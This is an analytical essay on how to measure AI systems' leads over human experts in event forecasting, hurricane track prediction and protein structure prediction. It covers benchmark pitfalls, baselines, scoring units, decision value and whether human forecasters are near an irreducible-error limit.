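Half of the ForecastBench score comes from questions about data series such as share prices, temperatures and economic statistics. A machine can download a series' whole history and calculate how often it has risen over a month, while a person with hundreds of questions to answer will probably have to guess. The question templates and data sources are also public now, so AI developers can build systems specifically for them, an opportunity the superforecasters did not have in 2024.

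FRI accepts that machines may have an advantage on dataset questions, so it gives more weight to Cassi's result on market questions. Good Judgment replies that many market questions are much like dataset questions. FRI's own examples include whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Many other market questions are nearly settled when FRI asks them. According to Dominus, about half have a market price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%.

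The questions that have resolved so far also lean towards short time horizons. A question about 2030 can't count towards anyone's accuracy yet.

This objection limits how widely the result applies, but it doesn't show that the result is wrong. If AI is better at forecasting inflation because it can process more data, it is still better. Good Judgment's clients mostly ask about unusual political situations with little data, and a high ForecastBench score is weaker evidence of how well AI can forecast those.

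### Are the systems copying the market?

FRI gives systems on the tournament leaderboard the market price from ten days before forecasts are due. Bastani and colleagues found in 2025 that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with these prices. It submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median difference from the price was half a percentage point. GPT-4.5 was the best AI system on market questions at the time, but its forecasts were so close to the prices it was given that its score was very weak evidence of its own ability to forecast.

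Models score much higher on market questions when they are given the market price. FRI has run its own basic models, which can't search for news, with and without it. Their median index on these questions was 51.5 without the price, barely better than always saying 50%, and 68.1 with it. Dominus calculates that submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so these models would have done better by copying it. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better than the unchanged price.

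The superforecasters also saw the market prices, and some relied on them. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." A fair comparison is therefore how much each side improved on those prices. Cassi scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6, both well above the 70.9 for copying the prices. Both also beat the 72.3 that someone would get by looking up the latest price on the due date. Copying therefore can't explain all of Cassi's score, unless Cassi was also lucky.

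Cassi deliberately uses the market price. If its forecast is far from the market's, a model reviews the disagreement and may change the forecast. In January, a version with this step scored nearly 0.01 better than one without it. Most human forecasters would also reconsider if they disagreed strongly with a market.

A system's forecast can be close to the market price without being copied from it. If the market price implies a 1% chance of an event, a competent forecaster who never looked at the market will probably give a similar number. To measure what a system adds on its own, FRI would have to test it without access to market prices, which is hard to enforce when the system can search the web.

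Two other pieces of evidence favour the superforecasters, but neither is strong. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) reports that leading models added almost no information to market prices over 25 ForecastBench rounds, while superforecasters added at least ten times as much. The human figure comes from the single round in 2024, and the preprint appeared a month before FRI announced Cassi's result.

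The other is a Financial Times test of forecasts of US Federal Reserve rate decisions. According to Good Judgment, an AI system did about as well as the market, and its written reasoning showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Before the September 2025 rate cut, for example, they put the probability of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system fell below 90%. But the test began with the November 2024 decision, and the Federal Reserve normally makes eight rate decisions a year, so the test can have covered only about 14. On a decision as predictable as the September one, forecasts of 100% and 90% differ by only 0.01 in Brier score.

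### Professionals and bots on the same questions

Metaculus avoids the problem of different questions by giving people and AI systems the same ones. For each comparison, it recruits ten "Pros", forecasters with excellent records on its website, and combines their forecasts into a team forecast, using the median for yes/no questions. It combines the forecasts of ten AI systems, which it calls bots, in the same way.

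Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026), published in September, reports the results of the spring 2026 tournament, in which 173 bots forecast on 297 questions and the Pros on 99 of those. Metaculus chose the team of ten bots by their scores on questions that the Pros did not answer. This largely answers the objection about many entries, because a bot that made the team by luck would not be expected to be lucky again on the shared questions.

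The Pros had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots had only the last hour and a half of the three days and could not see what the Pros had said. Forecasting later may occasionally have given the bots fresher news, though the Pros could revise their forecasts until the question closed.

The head-to-head score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

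head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

It is the difference between the two teams' logarithmic scores, multiplied by 100. If the event happens after the bots said 60% and the Pros 80%, the score is 100 × ln(0.6 / 0.8) = −29. Zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative average means that the Pros did better. The averages so far are:

| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
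|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The figures up to spring 2026 come from Metaculus. The last score comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December. The final interval was calculated from Wilson's reported p-value of 0.935.

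A score of −20 is a large defeat for the bots: if the Pros typically gave 80% to what happened, the bots gave it about 65%. On the same assumption, the bots gave it 79% in spring 2026 and 79.8% in summer. In July 2026, before the spring results were out, Good Judgment wrote that the Pros had won all these contests by a large margin.

The average difference in the spring was small. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but when the bots won, they often won by more. The difference was larger on some types of question. The bots were behind on the 63 yes/no questions (−2.5) and the nine multiple-choice questions (−5.0), and ahead on questions that asked for a number, such as the average US petrol price in April (+3.5). These samples are too small to show that bots are better with numbers, though that would fit their results on ForecastBench's dataset questions.

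The Pros look stronger when Metaculus ranks everyone individually. In the spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot. In the summer, four did, and Pros took six of the top ten places. One reason may be that the Pros could see one another's forecasts, so each Pro's forecast already contained some of the team's knowledge. The bots worked separately, so they had more to gain from having their forecasts combined. In the spring, the best bot alone scored −4.5 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2 or better.

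Adding weaker bots made the team worse. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1 against the Pros. Most bots are therefore still well behind the Pros, and only a team of the best bots has reached parity with them.

Those bots are specialised systems built around general models. Metaculus also runs simple bots, which search for news and give a model a fixed prompt. The best of these came second out of 96 in the second quarter of 2025 but only 18th out of 173 in spring 2026, so the software around the model now matters more. Nearly all the leading bots in the spring used OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and bots built on later models may already be better.

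### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is an open contest in which hundreds of people and some bots compete on the same leaderboard. Alexander reports in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that people took the first two places in the spring 2026 contest, which had about fifty questions, and an AI system from the company Preseen came third.

AI did even better in the summer Cup. On 20 August, before the contest ended, a bot called laertes led with 661 points, and the best human had 621. Bots held five of the top ten places, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that AI could not compete with the best people, but now thinks it is close, while still comparing these results to exhibition matches.

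The number of entrants makes Cup rankings hard to interpret. Metaculus's own bot, based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, finished 33rd of 1,130 in the spring, in the top 3%, but most entrants answered only some of the questions. Among the 54 who answered more than three-quarters of them, the bot was also 33rd, which is below the middle. With so many entrants and only fifty questions, finishing first also depends heavily on luck, and the leaderboard shows no margins of error. The next Cup runs until 1 January 2027.

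### How large could the remaining gap be?

Averaging the spring and summer Metaculus results with equal weight gives the bot team a score of about −0.8, with a 95% interval of roughly −4 to 3. This interval means that where the Pros gave 80% to what happened, the bots would typically have given between 77% and 82%. The results are consistent with a small lead for either the best AI systems or the best people, but not with a human lead close to the size of the one in early 2025.

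Finding out which team is ahead would take far more questions. The spring result, based on 99 questions, has a standard error of about 1.8 points. Metaculus would need around 840 questions for a true gap of 1.25 points to equal two standard errors. That would take more than eight tournaments of about a hundred questions each, and the bots would have changed many times by then.

As of December 2026, AI systems have caught up with the best human forecasters on ordinary short-term questions, but nobody has shown that they do better. AI systems are probably ahead on questions about data series. Alexander goes a little further, claiming that AI forecasters now "equal or beat" top human performance and citing ForecastBench and the summer Cup. Neither source is strong enough to support "beat", though "equal" fits the evidence well.

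Alexander also describes areas where AI is weaker or untested. One is conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if a certain party won the next election. AI did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions when FRI tested it about a year earlier, and researchers there believe it still trails the best superforecasters. Both human and AI forecasters have done badly on questions about AI itself. In the summer of 2026, the top forecasters of both kinds gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and it did.

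## How can a lead over people be measured once people use the AI?

Comparing AI with people is simplest when the people haven't seen the AI's answers, but hurricane forecasters now have. In 2025, NHC specialists mentioned DeepMind's model in many of the discussions they publish with their forecasts, according to WUSF (2025). Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) reports that the model gave them extra confidence to issue unusually aggressive forecasts before Hurricane Melissa. Those count as official forecasts in the NHC's tables, so the human score includes some of the AI's success.

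In CASP the change is even larger. AlphaFold2 led the best of the other groups by 18 points on difficult targets in 2020, while in 2024 the best group was slightly ahead of the AlphaFold3 server. Most groups in 2024 ran AlphaFold themselves, so the scores don't show that experts had caught up with AI. Kryshtafovych and colleagues say that groups usually beat plain AlphaFold through the way they used it, for example by generating very many structures or combining it with physics-based methods.

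### Which way the bias runs

Reading the AI's forecast usually makes its measured lead too small. Suppose an AI model has a typical error of 60 miles and an unaided specialist has one of 90, so the AI's error is 33% smaller. The specialist then starts to issue forecasts halfway between the two positions. If *a* and *h* are the typical (root mean square) errors of the AI and the specialist, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, then:

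error of the halfway forecast = ½√(*a*² + *h*² + 2*ρah*)

| Correlation between the errors | Specialist's new error | AI's measured lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 miles | 20% |
| 0.5 | 65 miles | 8% |
| 0 | 54 miles | −11% |

In the last row the specialist beats the AI because errors in different directions partly cancel. Hogsett said in the National Weather Service interview that AI and physics-based models make different types of errors, so forecasters can gain from combining the models.

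An AI's lead over people who use it is still worth knowing, since it shows whether they add anything to the AI. It doesn't show how far the AI has surpassed what people could do without it. It can also overstate the AI's lead over unaided people, if people use the AI so badly that they would have done better alone.

The 2025 hurricane results may show AI's influence on official forecasts. Over 2023–25, official track forecasts in the Atlantic had about the same skill as the best combinations of models, according to Cangialosi and colleagues. But in 2025 alone, the official errors at 72 hours were 7% smaller than those of one combination, HCCA, and 18% smaller than those of another, TVCA. In the eastern Pacific, they were 8% smaller than HCCA's and 19% smaller than those of TVCA's counterpart there. The forecasters may have drawn on DeepMind's model more than the combinations did, but with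 so few storms the difference could also be luck.

### Finding a baseline without AI

One remedy is to keep using human results from before the AI was released, as ForecastBench does with its superforecasters from 2024. AI systems released later cannot have influenced those forecasts, and reusing them costs nothing. However, the comparison depends on an adjustment for the AI and the people having answered different questions, and it assumes that people working without AI would do equally well today.

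We can try the same thing with hurricanes. In 2020–24, before the NHC used AI models in real-time forecasting, its official 72-hour track forecasts in the Atlantic had errors 69.6% smaller than those of CLIPER5, a simple reference forecast. On the 2025 cases, CLIPER5 missed by 293.5 nautical miles, so forecasters with the 2020–24 level of skill would have missed by 293.5 × (1 − 0.696), or about 89 nautical miles. DeepMind's model missed by 66.5, so its lead over this frozen baseline is 25%, compared with 18% over the official 2025 forecasts.

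In the eastern Pacific, the same calculation raises DeepMind's lead from 14% to 38%. Reading one new model seems unlikely to explain all of that difference. A frozen baseline excludes the AI's influence on people, but it also excludes everything else that has changed. Conventional models may have improved since 2020–24, and the season's storms may have been easy in ways that CLIPER5 does not capture. In the Atlantic, CLIPER5's errors explained only 40% of the year-to-year variance in official 72-hour errors over 1990–2009.

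Another remedy is a control group that works without AI. Hurricane specialists could write down a forecast before opening the AI models' output and then revise it. This would take some of the three hours they have for each forecast, and they would still remember what the AI predicted six hours earlier. An unaided group in CASP would have to go back to software from before 2020, so its score would be a poor measure of today's experts. Event forecasters would have to avoid AI-written search summaries, and perhaps market prices, which traders may have set with AI's help.

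Metaculus recruits its professional forecasters afresh for each tournament, so its human baseline doesn't go out of date. But Metaculus doesn't mention in its report on the spring 2026 tournament whether the professionals consulted AI. A new baseline is also expensive and slow to produce. Alexander says a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks to answer a question.

The most informative design scores AI alone, people alone and people with AI on the same cases. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) describes an earlier tournament of this kind, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which compared people, statistical models and people who could see the models' forecasts. CASP regularly runs AlphaFold servers as an AI-only comparison, but it has no group of people without AI. In 2024 it also tested the effect of giving entrants more AI output, by providing about 8,000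 extra AlphaFold-generated structures for many targets. These helped some weaker groups but generally did not bring predictions closer to the experimental structures.

Researchers can also measure how much an AI improves a human forecast. The system in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) did worse than the market on a set of questions from heavily traded prediction markets, but combining its forecasts with the market's did better than the market alone. The AI therefore had some information that the traders had missed, because adding its forecasts would not have helped if traders had already used everything in them.

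### Two studies of people forecasting with AI

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024) reports a preregistered experiment in which 991 people answered six forecasting questions with an AI assistant. One group had an assistant that gave advice in the style of a superforecaster. Another group had one that was designed to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar events happen). The control group had an older model that gave no numerical predictions.

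The two newer assistants improved accuracy by 24–28% over the control group. Surprisingly, the bad adviser helped about as much as the good one. One question strongly affected the result, and without it the gains were 41% for the good adviser and 29% for the bad one. The experiment had many participants but very few questions, so we don't know how well its results would generalise to other questions. The control group also had an assistant, so the experiment measured the benefit of a better assistant rather than of having one at all.

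Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, compared people alone, AI alone and people with AI. The pilot study placed 78 students and other adults in teams of three, of which 12 worked without AI and 14 with one of four language models. Each team discussed ten questions from the prediction market Polymarket, but every member entered a separate forecast. Ming then sorted the people with AI into three groups according to how they had used it. These are their Brier scores, multiplied by 100:

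| Forecasters | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 35 | 14.7 |
| AI alone | 4 models | 5.5 |
| All people with AI | 42 | 13.6 |
| – mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| – used the AI to check their own guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| – reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| Market price | – | 3.5 |

People with AI did only slightly better than people without it, and much worse than the AI. Those who checked their own guesses would have done better by answering 50% every time, which scores 25. If researchers had tested only people with AI, the AI would have seemed to lead by 8.1 points, close to its 9.2-point lead over people alone, but it would have seemed to be behind if they had tested only the nine best users.

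There are several reasons to be very cautious about these numbers. Ming did not assign people to a way of using the AI, so the nine best users may simply have been better forecasters. People who mostly adopted the AI's answer scored 10.4, but even the worst of the four models scored 7.1. This gap is hard to explain if people really copied the AI. The scores of people working alone also appear to vary by only about one point around their average, while luck alone should produce a spread of several points with ten questions each. Ming also excluded a participant with a negative Brier score, which is impossible, so the data may contain other errors. A larger study is in preparation.

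Results from business are also mixed. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a large field experiment on forecasting demand in shops. Whether human intervention helped depended on uncertainty and the time horizon, and AI did best on its own when uncertainty was high and the horizon was short.

### One lead in several units

Even with a good baseline, the same lead can look large or small depending on the unit. At 72 hours in the Atlantic in 2025, the official track error was 81.4 nautical miles and DeepMind's was 66.5:

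| Unit | DeepMind's lead |
|---|---|
| Distance | 14.9 nautical miles |
| Error relative to the official forecast | 18% less |
| Skill relative to CLIPER5 | 5 percentage points |
| Lead time | About 9 hours |
| Years of past progress | About 3 to 12 |
| Share of the remaining error removed | 18%, or more if some error is irreducible |

We calculate the lead time by finding how many hours ahead the official forecast was as accurate as DeepMind's 72-hour forecast, which had an error of 66.5 miles. The official error was 62.2 miles at 60 hours and 81.4 miles at 72 hours. If it grew steadily in between, it reached 66.5 miles 22% of the way through that interval, or about 2.7 hours after the 60-hour mark. DeepMind's 72-hour forecast was therefore as accurate as the specialists' forecast at about 63 hours.

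The two official figures come from slightly different samples, of 117 and 103 forecasts. The calculated lead also depends on whose error is used as the starting point. DeepMind's error reached the official 81.4 miles at about 80 hours, which gives a lead of 8 hours instead of 9.

Lead time is easy to understand because it shows how much earlier people can have a forecast of a given accuracy. But it depends on how fast errors grow as well as on the gap in accuracy between forecasters. At 48 hours DeepMind's error was 16% smaller, a slightly smaller percentage lead than at 72 hours, yet its lead time was almost 13 hours because official errors grew more slowly around that range.

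Converting a lead into years of past progress requires assuming that we know the usual rate of progress and that it would have continued. Cangialosi and colleagues report that official Atlantic track errors at one to three days fell by about 75% over the past couple of decades. If that took 20 years at a steady rate, errors fell by 6.7% a year, and DeepMind's 18% lead equals about three years. But the official 72-hour error in 2025 was only 5% below the average for 2020–24. Counting from the middle of that period, errors fell by 5% in three years, and at that rate the same lead equals more than 11 years. In the eastern Pacific, the five-year averages have generally levelled off, so almost any lead there would equal a very large number of years.

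The share of the remaining error that DeepMind removed depends on how accurate a forecast can be. If the best possible forecast would have no error, DeepMind removed 14.9 of 81.4 miles, or 18%. If the best possible forecast would still miss by 40 miles on average, only 41.4 miles could be removed, and DeepMind removed 36% of them. This share may be the most meaningful unit, but nobody knows the average error of the best possible forecast.

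People can also choose a unit that supports their point. In April 2026, superforecasters still led AI on ForecastBench's market questions, by 80.3 to 75.8 on the Brier Index. Good Judgment converted these figures to Brier scores of roughly 0.039 and 0.059 and said that the AI's error was about 50% larger. It could also have said that the superforecasters' error was a third smaller, or that the gap was 4.5 points out of 100 on the Brier Index.

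### Why equal steps on a score are not equal steps in ability

The five-point difference in skill between DeepMind and the specialists would have meant less if both had scored lower, because going from 20% to 25% skill removes only 6% of a forecaster's error, while going from 95% to 100% removes all the error that remains.

GDT_TS, CASP's score for protein backbones, behaves differently. Suppose that a model's errors follow a bell curve in each of the three dimensions, with the same spread for every residue. If we ignore the refitting at each cutoff, halving the typical error (RMSD) again and again changes the score like this:

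| RMSD | GDT_TS | Gain from halving the error |
|---|---|---|
| 8 Å | 19 | – |
| 4 Å | 44 | 25 |
| 2 Å | 68 | 24 |
| 1 Å | 90 | 22 |
| 0.5 Å | 99.8 | 10 |
| 0.25 Å | 100 | 0.2 |

Two systems that score 99.8 and 100 could therefore differ as much in accuracy as two that score 19 and 44. In practice, errors in the experimental structures would hide most of the difference between the first two.

Measuring the error directly avoids this compression, but halving the error doesn't always reflect the same gain in ability either. Getting from 8 Å to 4 Å may take only a rough idea of the protein's fold, while getting from 1 Å to 0.5 Å may require knowing how each side chain packs.

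An AI's lead measured in standard deviations among people depends on who takes part. Suppose specialists miss by 60 km on average and an AI by 50 km. If the specialists' averages have a standard deviation of 2 km, the AI is five standard deviations ahead. If the organisers add some beginners, so that the average rises to 65 km and the standard deviation to 15 km, the AI is only one standard deviation ahead with the same forecasts.

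Within the human range, we can at least convert standard deviations into ranks. On a bell curve, someone two standard deviations above average is better than about 98% of people. Six standard deviations would correspond to roughly one person in a billion, but no study can test enough people to check whether the curve still holds that far from the average. Above the best person's score, standard deviations can only give a rank in a hypothetical population.

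### Can any unit compare the three fields?

The most obvious measure of a lead is the percentage reduction in error. AlphaFold2's median backbone error in 2020 was 66% smaller than that of the next best method, and DeepMind's 72-hour track error was 18% smaller than the official forecast's. On ForecastBench's market questions, Cassi's Brier score in August 2026 was about 8% lower than the superforecasters', though this could easily be luck.

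These percentages are not really comparable, because only the Brier score squares its errors. If we squared the hurricane errors, DeepMind's lead would be 33%. Much of a Brier score may also be error that no forecaster could avoid, which can hide even a huge difference in ability. On questions with a true chance of 50%, a perfect forecaster scores no better than someone who knows nothing and always says 50%.

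Lead time can measure an AI's lead in hurricane forecasting and, with some effort, in event forecasting. Market prices on ForecastBench questions improve from a Brier score of about 0.084 to 0.077 over ten days, so Cassi's lead of 0.005 equals about a week, with a margin of error of more than a month either way. The measure does not apply to proteins, because a protein's structure does not become easier to predict as the contest's deadline approaches.

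Another option is to count how often the AI's answer is closer to the truth. At CASP in 2020, AlphaFold2 beat the best model from any other group on 36 of 38 difficult targets. But counting wins makes the fields look comparable by ignoring the size of the errors. The professionals clearly won the spring 2026 Metaculus tournament by this count, with 64% of the questions, although the average scores were almost level.

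None of these units supports a general claim such as "AI is further ahead in protein structure than in hurricane tracks". The share of reducible error removed would come closest, but calculating it requires a good estimate of the irreducible error in each field.

### When a better forecast changes a decision

People who use forecasts care about what they can do with them. Meteorologists often study this with the cost–loss model. A user can pay a cost *C* for protection, or do nothing and lose *L* if the event happens. If the event has probability *p*, doing nothing costs *pL* on average. It is therefore worth paying for protection when *pL* is greater than *C*, or:

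*p* > *C*/*L*

Suppose a fruit grower can run heaters for €1,000, and would lose €10,000 if frost came while they were off. The grower should run them whenever the chance of frost is above 10%. Now consider two improvements to the forecast:

| True chance of frost | Old forecast | New forecast | Gain in expected Brier score | Value to the grower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 80% | 0.04 | €0 |
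| 12% | 8% | 12% | 0.0016 | €200 |

The first improvement is 25 times as large as the second on the Brier score, but it is worth nothing because the grower would run the heaters either way. The second changes the decision, so the grower pays €1,000 instead of facing an expected loss of €1,200.

For a neighbour whose protection costs €7,000, the threshold is 70%, so the first improvement is worth €1,000 and the second is worth nothing. A gain in score may therefore change many decisions or none, depending on the users' thresholds.

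The Brier score does measure usefulness for one particular group of users. Imagine that everyone would lose the same amount, which we can set to 1, and that every ratio *C*/*L* between 0 and 1 is equally common. After a forecast of *f*, everyone with a ratio below *f* pays for protection, which costs *f*²/2 on average across the whole group. The others lose (1 − *f*) if the event happens. With perfect foresight, the group would have paid 1/2 if the event happened and nothing otherwise. With *o* as the outcome, coded 1 or 0, the extra cost of the imperfect forecast is:

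*f*²/2 + (1 − *f*)*o* − *o*/2 = (*f* − *o*)²/2

This is half the Brier score. Real users' thresholds are not spread so evenly. When a disaster would cost far more than preparing for it, the thresholds are low, so small differences between low probabilities matter most.

Something similar applies to hurricane tracks. In the Atlantic in 2026, the NHC's forecast cone has a radius of 95 nautical miles at 72 hours, which is large enough to cover two-thirds of the official track errors from the past five years. If all those errors shrank by 18%, the radius would be about 78 nautical miles. A town in the middle of the cone would probably prepare in either case, but one 85 nautical miles from the forecast track would fall outside the smaller cone and might decide differently. A better track forecast also doesn't identify a storm's hazards by itself. Michael Brennan, the NHC's director, told Meszaros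 that forecasters have to translate a storm's forecast into its hazards, which are what people most need to know about.

In a study of AI-assisted sales forecasts for a bakery, described in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, minimising the forecast error did not necessarily produce the best business outcome either. One possible reason is that running out of bread and throwing it away have different costs, while a standard error measure treats them alike.

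A forecast's usefulness also depends on its price and speed. If a better decision would save €500, a team of superforecasters that charges thousands of euros and takes weeks to answer isn't worth hiring, but an equally accurate AI system that costs a few euros and answers within the hour would be worth using.

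## Does a small lead mean that people were already near the limit?

When AI barely beats the best people, or only matches them, one possible reason is that they had left little room for improvement. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied this argument to event forecasting in 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. Their essay argues that AI will transform society gradually, as electricity did, and that people can stay in control of it. The argument about forecasting has three steps:

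1. Events depend partly on chance, so even a perfect forecaster would make some errors.
2. The best human forecasters make few errors beyond these.
3. Therefore even a far more capable AI could forecast only slightly better than they do.

Narayanan and Kapoor think there are relatively few real-world tasks in which AI will far outperform people, as it does in chess. They predicted that "AI will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and use simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

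The forecasting prediction has held so far, since the best AI systems have matched top forecasters but have not clearly passed them. It may be hard to settle, though, because "meaningfully" has no numerical threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that it is unclear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration.

Narayanan and Kapoor's wider thesis doesn't seem to depend on the prediction. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they restate the core of that thesis as a claim about the long chain of steps between a new AI capability and its effects on society. They argue that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system.

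### What a small lead can tell us

It is hard to dispute that some error is irreducible. Whether people are close to that minimum is much less certain, and a contest between people and AI can't settle it alone. Let *H* be the people's average error, *A* the AI's, and *F* the lowest expected error that anyone could achieve. The people's distance from the limit is:

*H* − *F* = (*H* − *A*) + (*A* − *F*)

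The contest measures only *H* − *A*. Suppose people have a Brier score of 0.150 and an AI has 0.145. If the limit is 0.140, people could improve by only 0.010. If the limit is 0.050, they could improve by 0.100, and the AI by 0.095. A large lead is more informative, because people must be at least that far from the limit.

AI could also have reached parity for reasons unrelated to a limit. AI forecasters use articles written by people and often market prices set by people, which may keep them near the human level. Or they may be at that level only temporarily as they improve. The bot team's score against Metaculus's professionals rose from −20 to about −1 in roughly a year, and a system that improves that fast will be level with people at some point, wherever the limit is. Alexander wrote in July 2026 that we should have a good idea within a year whether AI will level off, and a decisive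 answer within two.

We may not have to wait that long, because disagreements between equally good forecasters also contain information about the limit. If two forecasters give probabilities *f* and *g*, then:

Brier score of their average forecast = average of their two scores − (*f* − *g*)²/4

Suppose a team of people and a team of bots have the same score over many questions, but their forecasts typically differ by 20 percentage points. Averaging them would improve the score by 0.2²/4 = 0.01, so neither team is at the limit. If they typically differ by 4 points, averaging improves the score by only 0.0004. Both teams might be close to the limit, or they might be making the same mistakes. Metaculus could run this calculation on the questions that its professionals and bots both answered.

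### Plateaus that ended

Experts have stopped improving, which is another reason to suspect a limit, but this shows only that nobody has found a better method. A limit applies to every possible method, including those that nobody has invented yet.

Progress on difficult proteins had stalled until deep learning, and hurricane forecasting in the eastern Pacific had also reached a plateau. Cangialosi and colleagues report that official track errors at four and five days fell by 45–55% from 2001 but levelled off in recent years. Forecast skill levelled off too, so the plateau was probably not just due to a run of difficult storms. At 96 hours, the official forecast's skill against CLIPER5, a simple reference forecast, averaged 68% in 2020–24. In 2025 DeepMind's model reached 82%, and its average error was 27% smaller than the official forecast's.

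The official forecast's error also fell below its plateau that year. At 96 hours, it was 30% below the average for the previous five years, while CLIPER5's error was only 5% below its own average, so easier storms explain little of the improvement. DeepMind's 27% lead is a rough figure because there were so few storms, but the earlier level of error was evidently not the limit.

### How to recognise a real limit

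Some plateaus probably reflect a limit. Kryshtafovych and colleagues attribute CASP's flat single-protein scores to experimental uncertainty. Other researchers have measured how far two experiments on the same protein disagree, which makes this explanation more convincing than it would be from the flat scores alone.

Showing that a limit is real generally requires repeating the process being predicted from the same starting point and measuring how much the outcomes vary. Weather researchers do this with simulations, but event forecasters have no way to rerun something like an election.

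But researchers can rerun a game. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) is using *Freeciv*, a clone of the strategy game *Civilization*, to study how well AI predicts the effects of a decision. The researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play on as often as they like. The same method could measure irreducible error. If a city falls in 700 of 1,000 replays, its true chance of falling is about 70%. Researchers could then measure how far human and AI forecasts are from the true chances, at least within the game.

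### Is politics as unpredictable as sport?

For real events, the best evidence of a limit comes from comparing simple methods with elaborate ones. A 2010 study co-written by Daniel Reeves found that prediction markets were barely more accurate than simple statistical models at predicting film revenues, American football and baseball. In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, Reeves compares most forecasting to predicting next month's weather and expects that over the next couple of years AI will become only slightly better than people at forecasting.

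In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander replies that the markets' gains look small partly because sport is unusually hard to predict. Leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched. For football, the markets' error was only 3% lower than that of a model that used home advantage and each team's record. But that improvement was half as large as the one from including teams' records in the model.

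Reeves and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They looked separately at games between teams with winning records and teams with losing records, where the result should be easier to predict. The best market had an error of 13.0 points and the simple model 13.5, so the gap was still small.

The sports results don't transfer well to politics. The sports markets' Brier score was about 0.04 better than that of always saying 50%, while Metaculus's professionals were about 0.13 better on their mostly geopolitical questions, so the sports figure is far from a general limit. Part of the difference comes from easy questions, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month, which is much easier to predict than any football match.

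Alexander puts the chance that AI will go far beyond top forecasters at about 70%, and sketches how much better it might become by borrowing the size of earlier advances. The estimates use a scale on which an average person scores 0, professional superforecasters about 35 and a perfect forecaster 100:

| If AI's lead over the best people is as large as | AI's score | AI's forecast for an event that will happen, when the market says 50% |
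|---|---|---|
| prediction markets' lead over simple models | 56 | 54% |
| the lead of Samotsvety, a top forecasting team, over other professionals | 65 | 56% |
| chess programs' lead over top players | 85 | 62% |

Alexander acknowledges that these calculations are rough. Each row also assumes that the gain will match one from somewhere else, so the table illustrates possible leads but isn't evidence for any of them. It does show how the two sides could agree on the facts and still disagree about the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor might not consider a move from 50% to 54% a meaningful improvement, while Alexander would find it exciting.

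Forecasts of AI progress provide better evidence that people had room to improve. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared such forecasts with what happened over the following 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI researchers did better, and the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. More accurate forecasts were available at the time, although it was harder to know whom to believe. Because these forecasts all concern one trend, their errors are closer to one large error than to many independent ones.

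### Do large leads mean that AI can surpass people at most things?

Some people conclude from AI's successes that human experts were far from the limit. Expert groups had worked on protein structures for decades, and hurricane specialists have excellent software and learn within days how wrong they were. If even they were far from the limit, people in fields with slower and vaguer feedback may be further from it. Reeves thinks forecasting is near its ceiling, and compares judging AI by it to judging AI by Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill. Reeves expects AI to become "wildly superhuman at most things" and sees mathematics and programming as the early signs.

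Poor feedback holds back AI as well as people, so there may be plenty of room above human level that AI can't easily reach. AlphaFold and DeepMind's hurricane model both had large archives to learn from, but by 2024 deep learning had brought little progress in predicting RNA structures, far fewer of which are known.

Data can also be slow or dangerous to collect. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AlphaZero, which learned chess in hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars, which took more than two decades because each round of learning had to be safe enough for real roads. They also argue that the easier a task is to score, the less it tends to resemble complicated professional work. The three fields here are among the easiest to score, so they are a poor sample of the work people do.

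AlphaFold2's lead in protein structure prediction is also weak evidence about how close human reasoning comes to a limit, because the experts it beat were using other software.

These leads also belong to specialised systems, such as AlphaFold and DeepMind's hurricane model, which can't do each other's tasks. In *Dream-Folding-Bench*, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested what general-purpose AI can do without such a system. They gave 12 coding agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic the proteins from CASP's 2024 round. The agents had a fixed time for each protein and could write programs, but could not use other neural networks such as AlphaFold.

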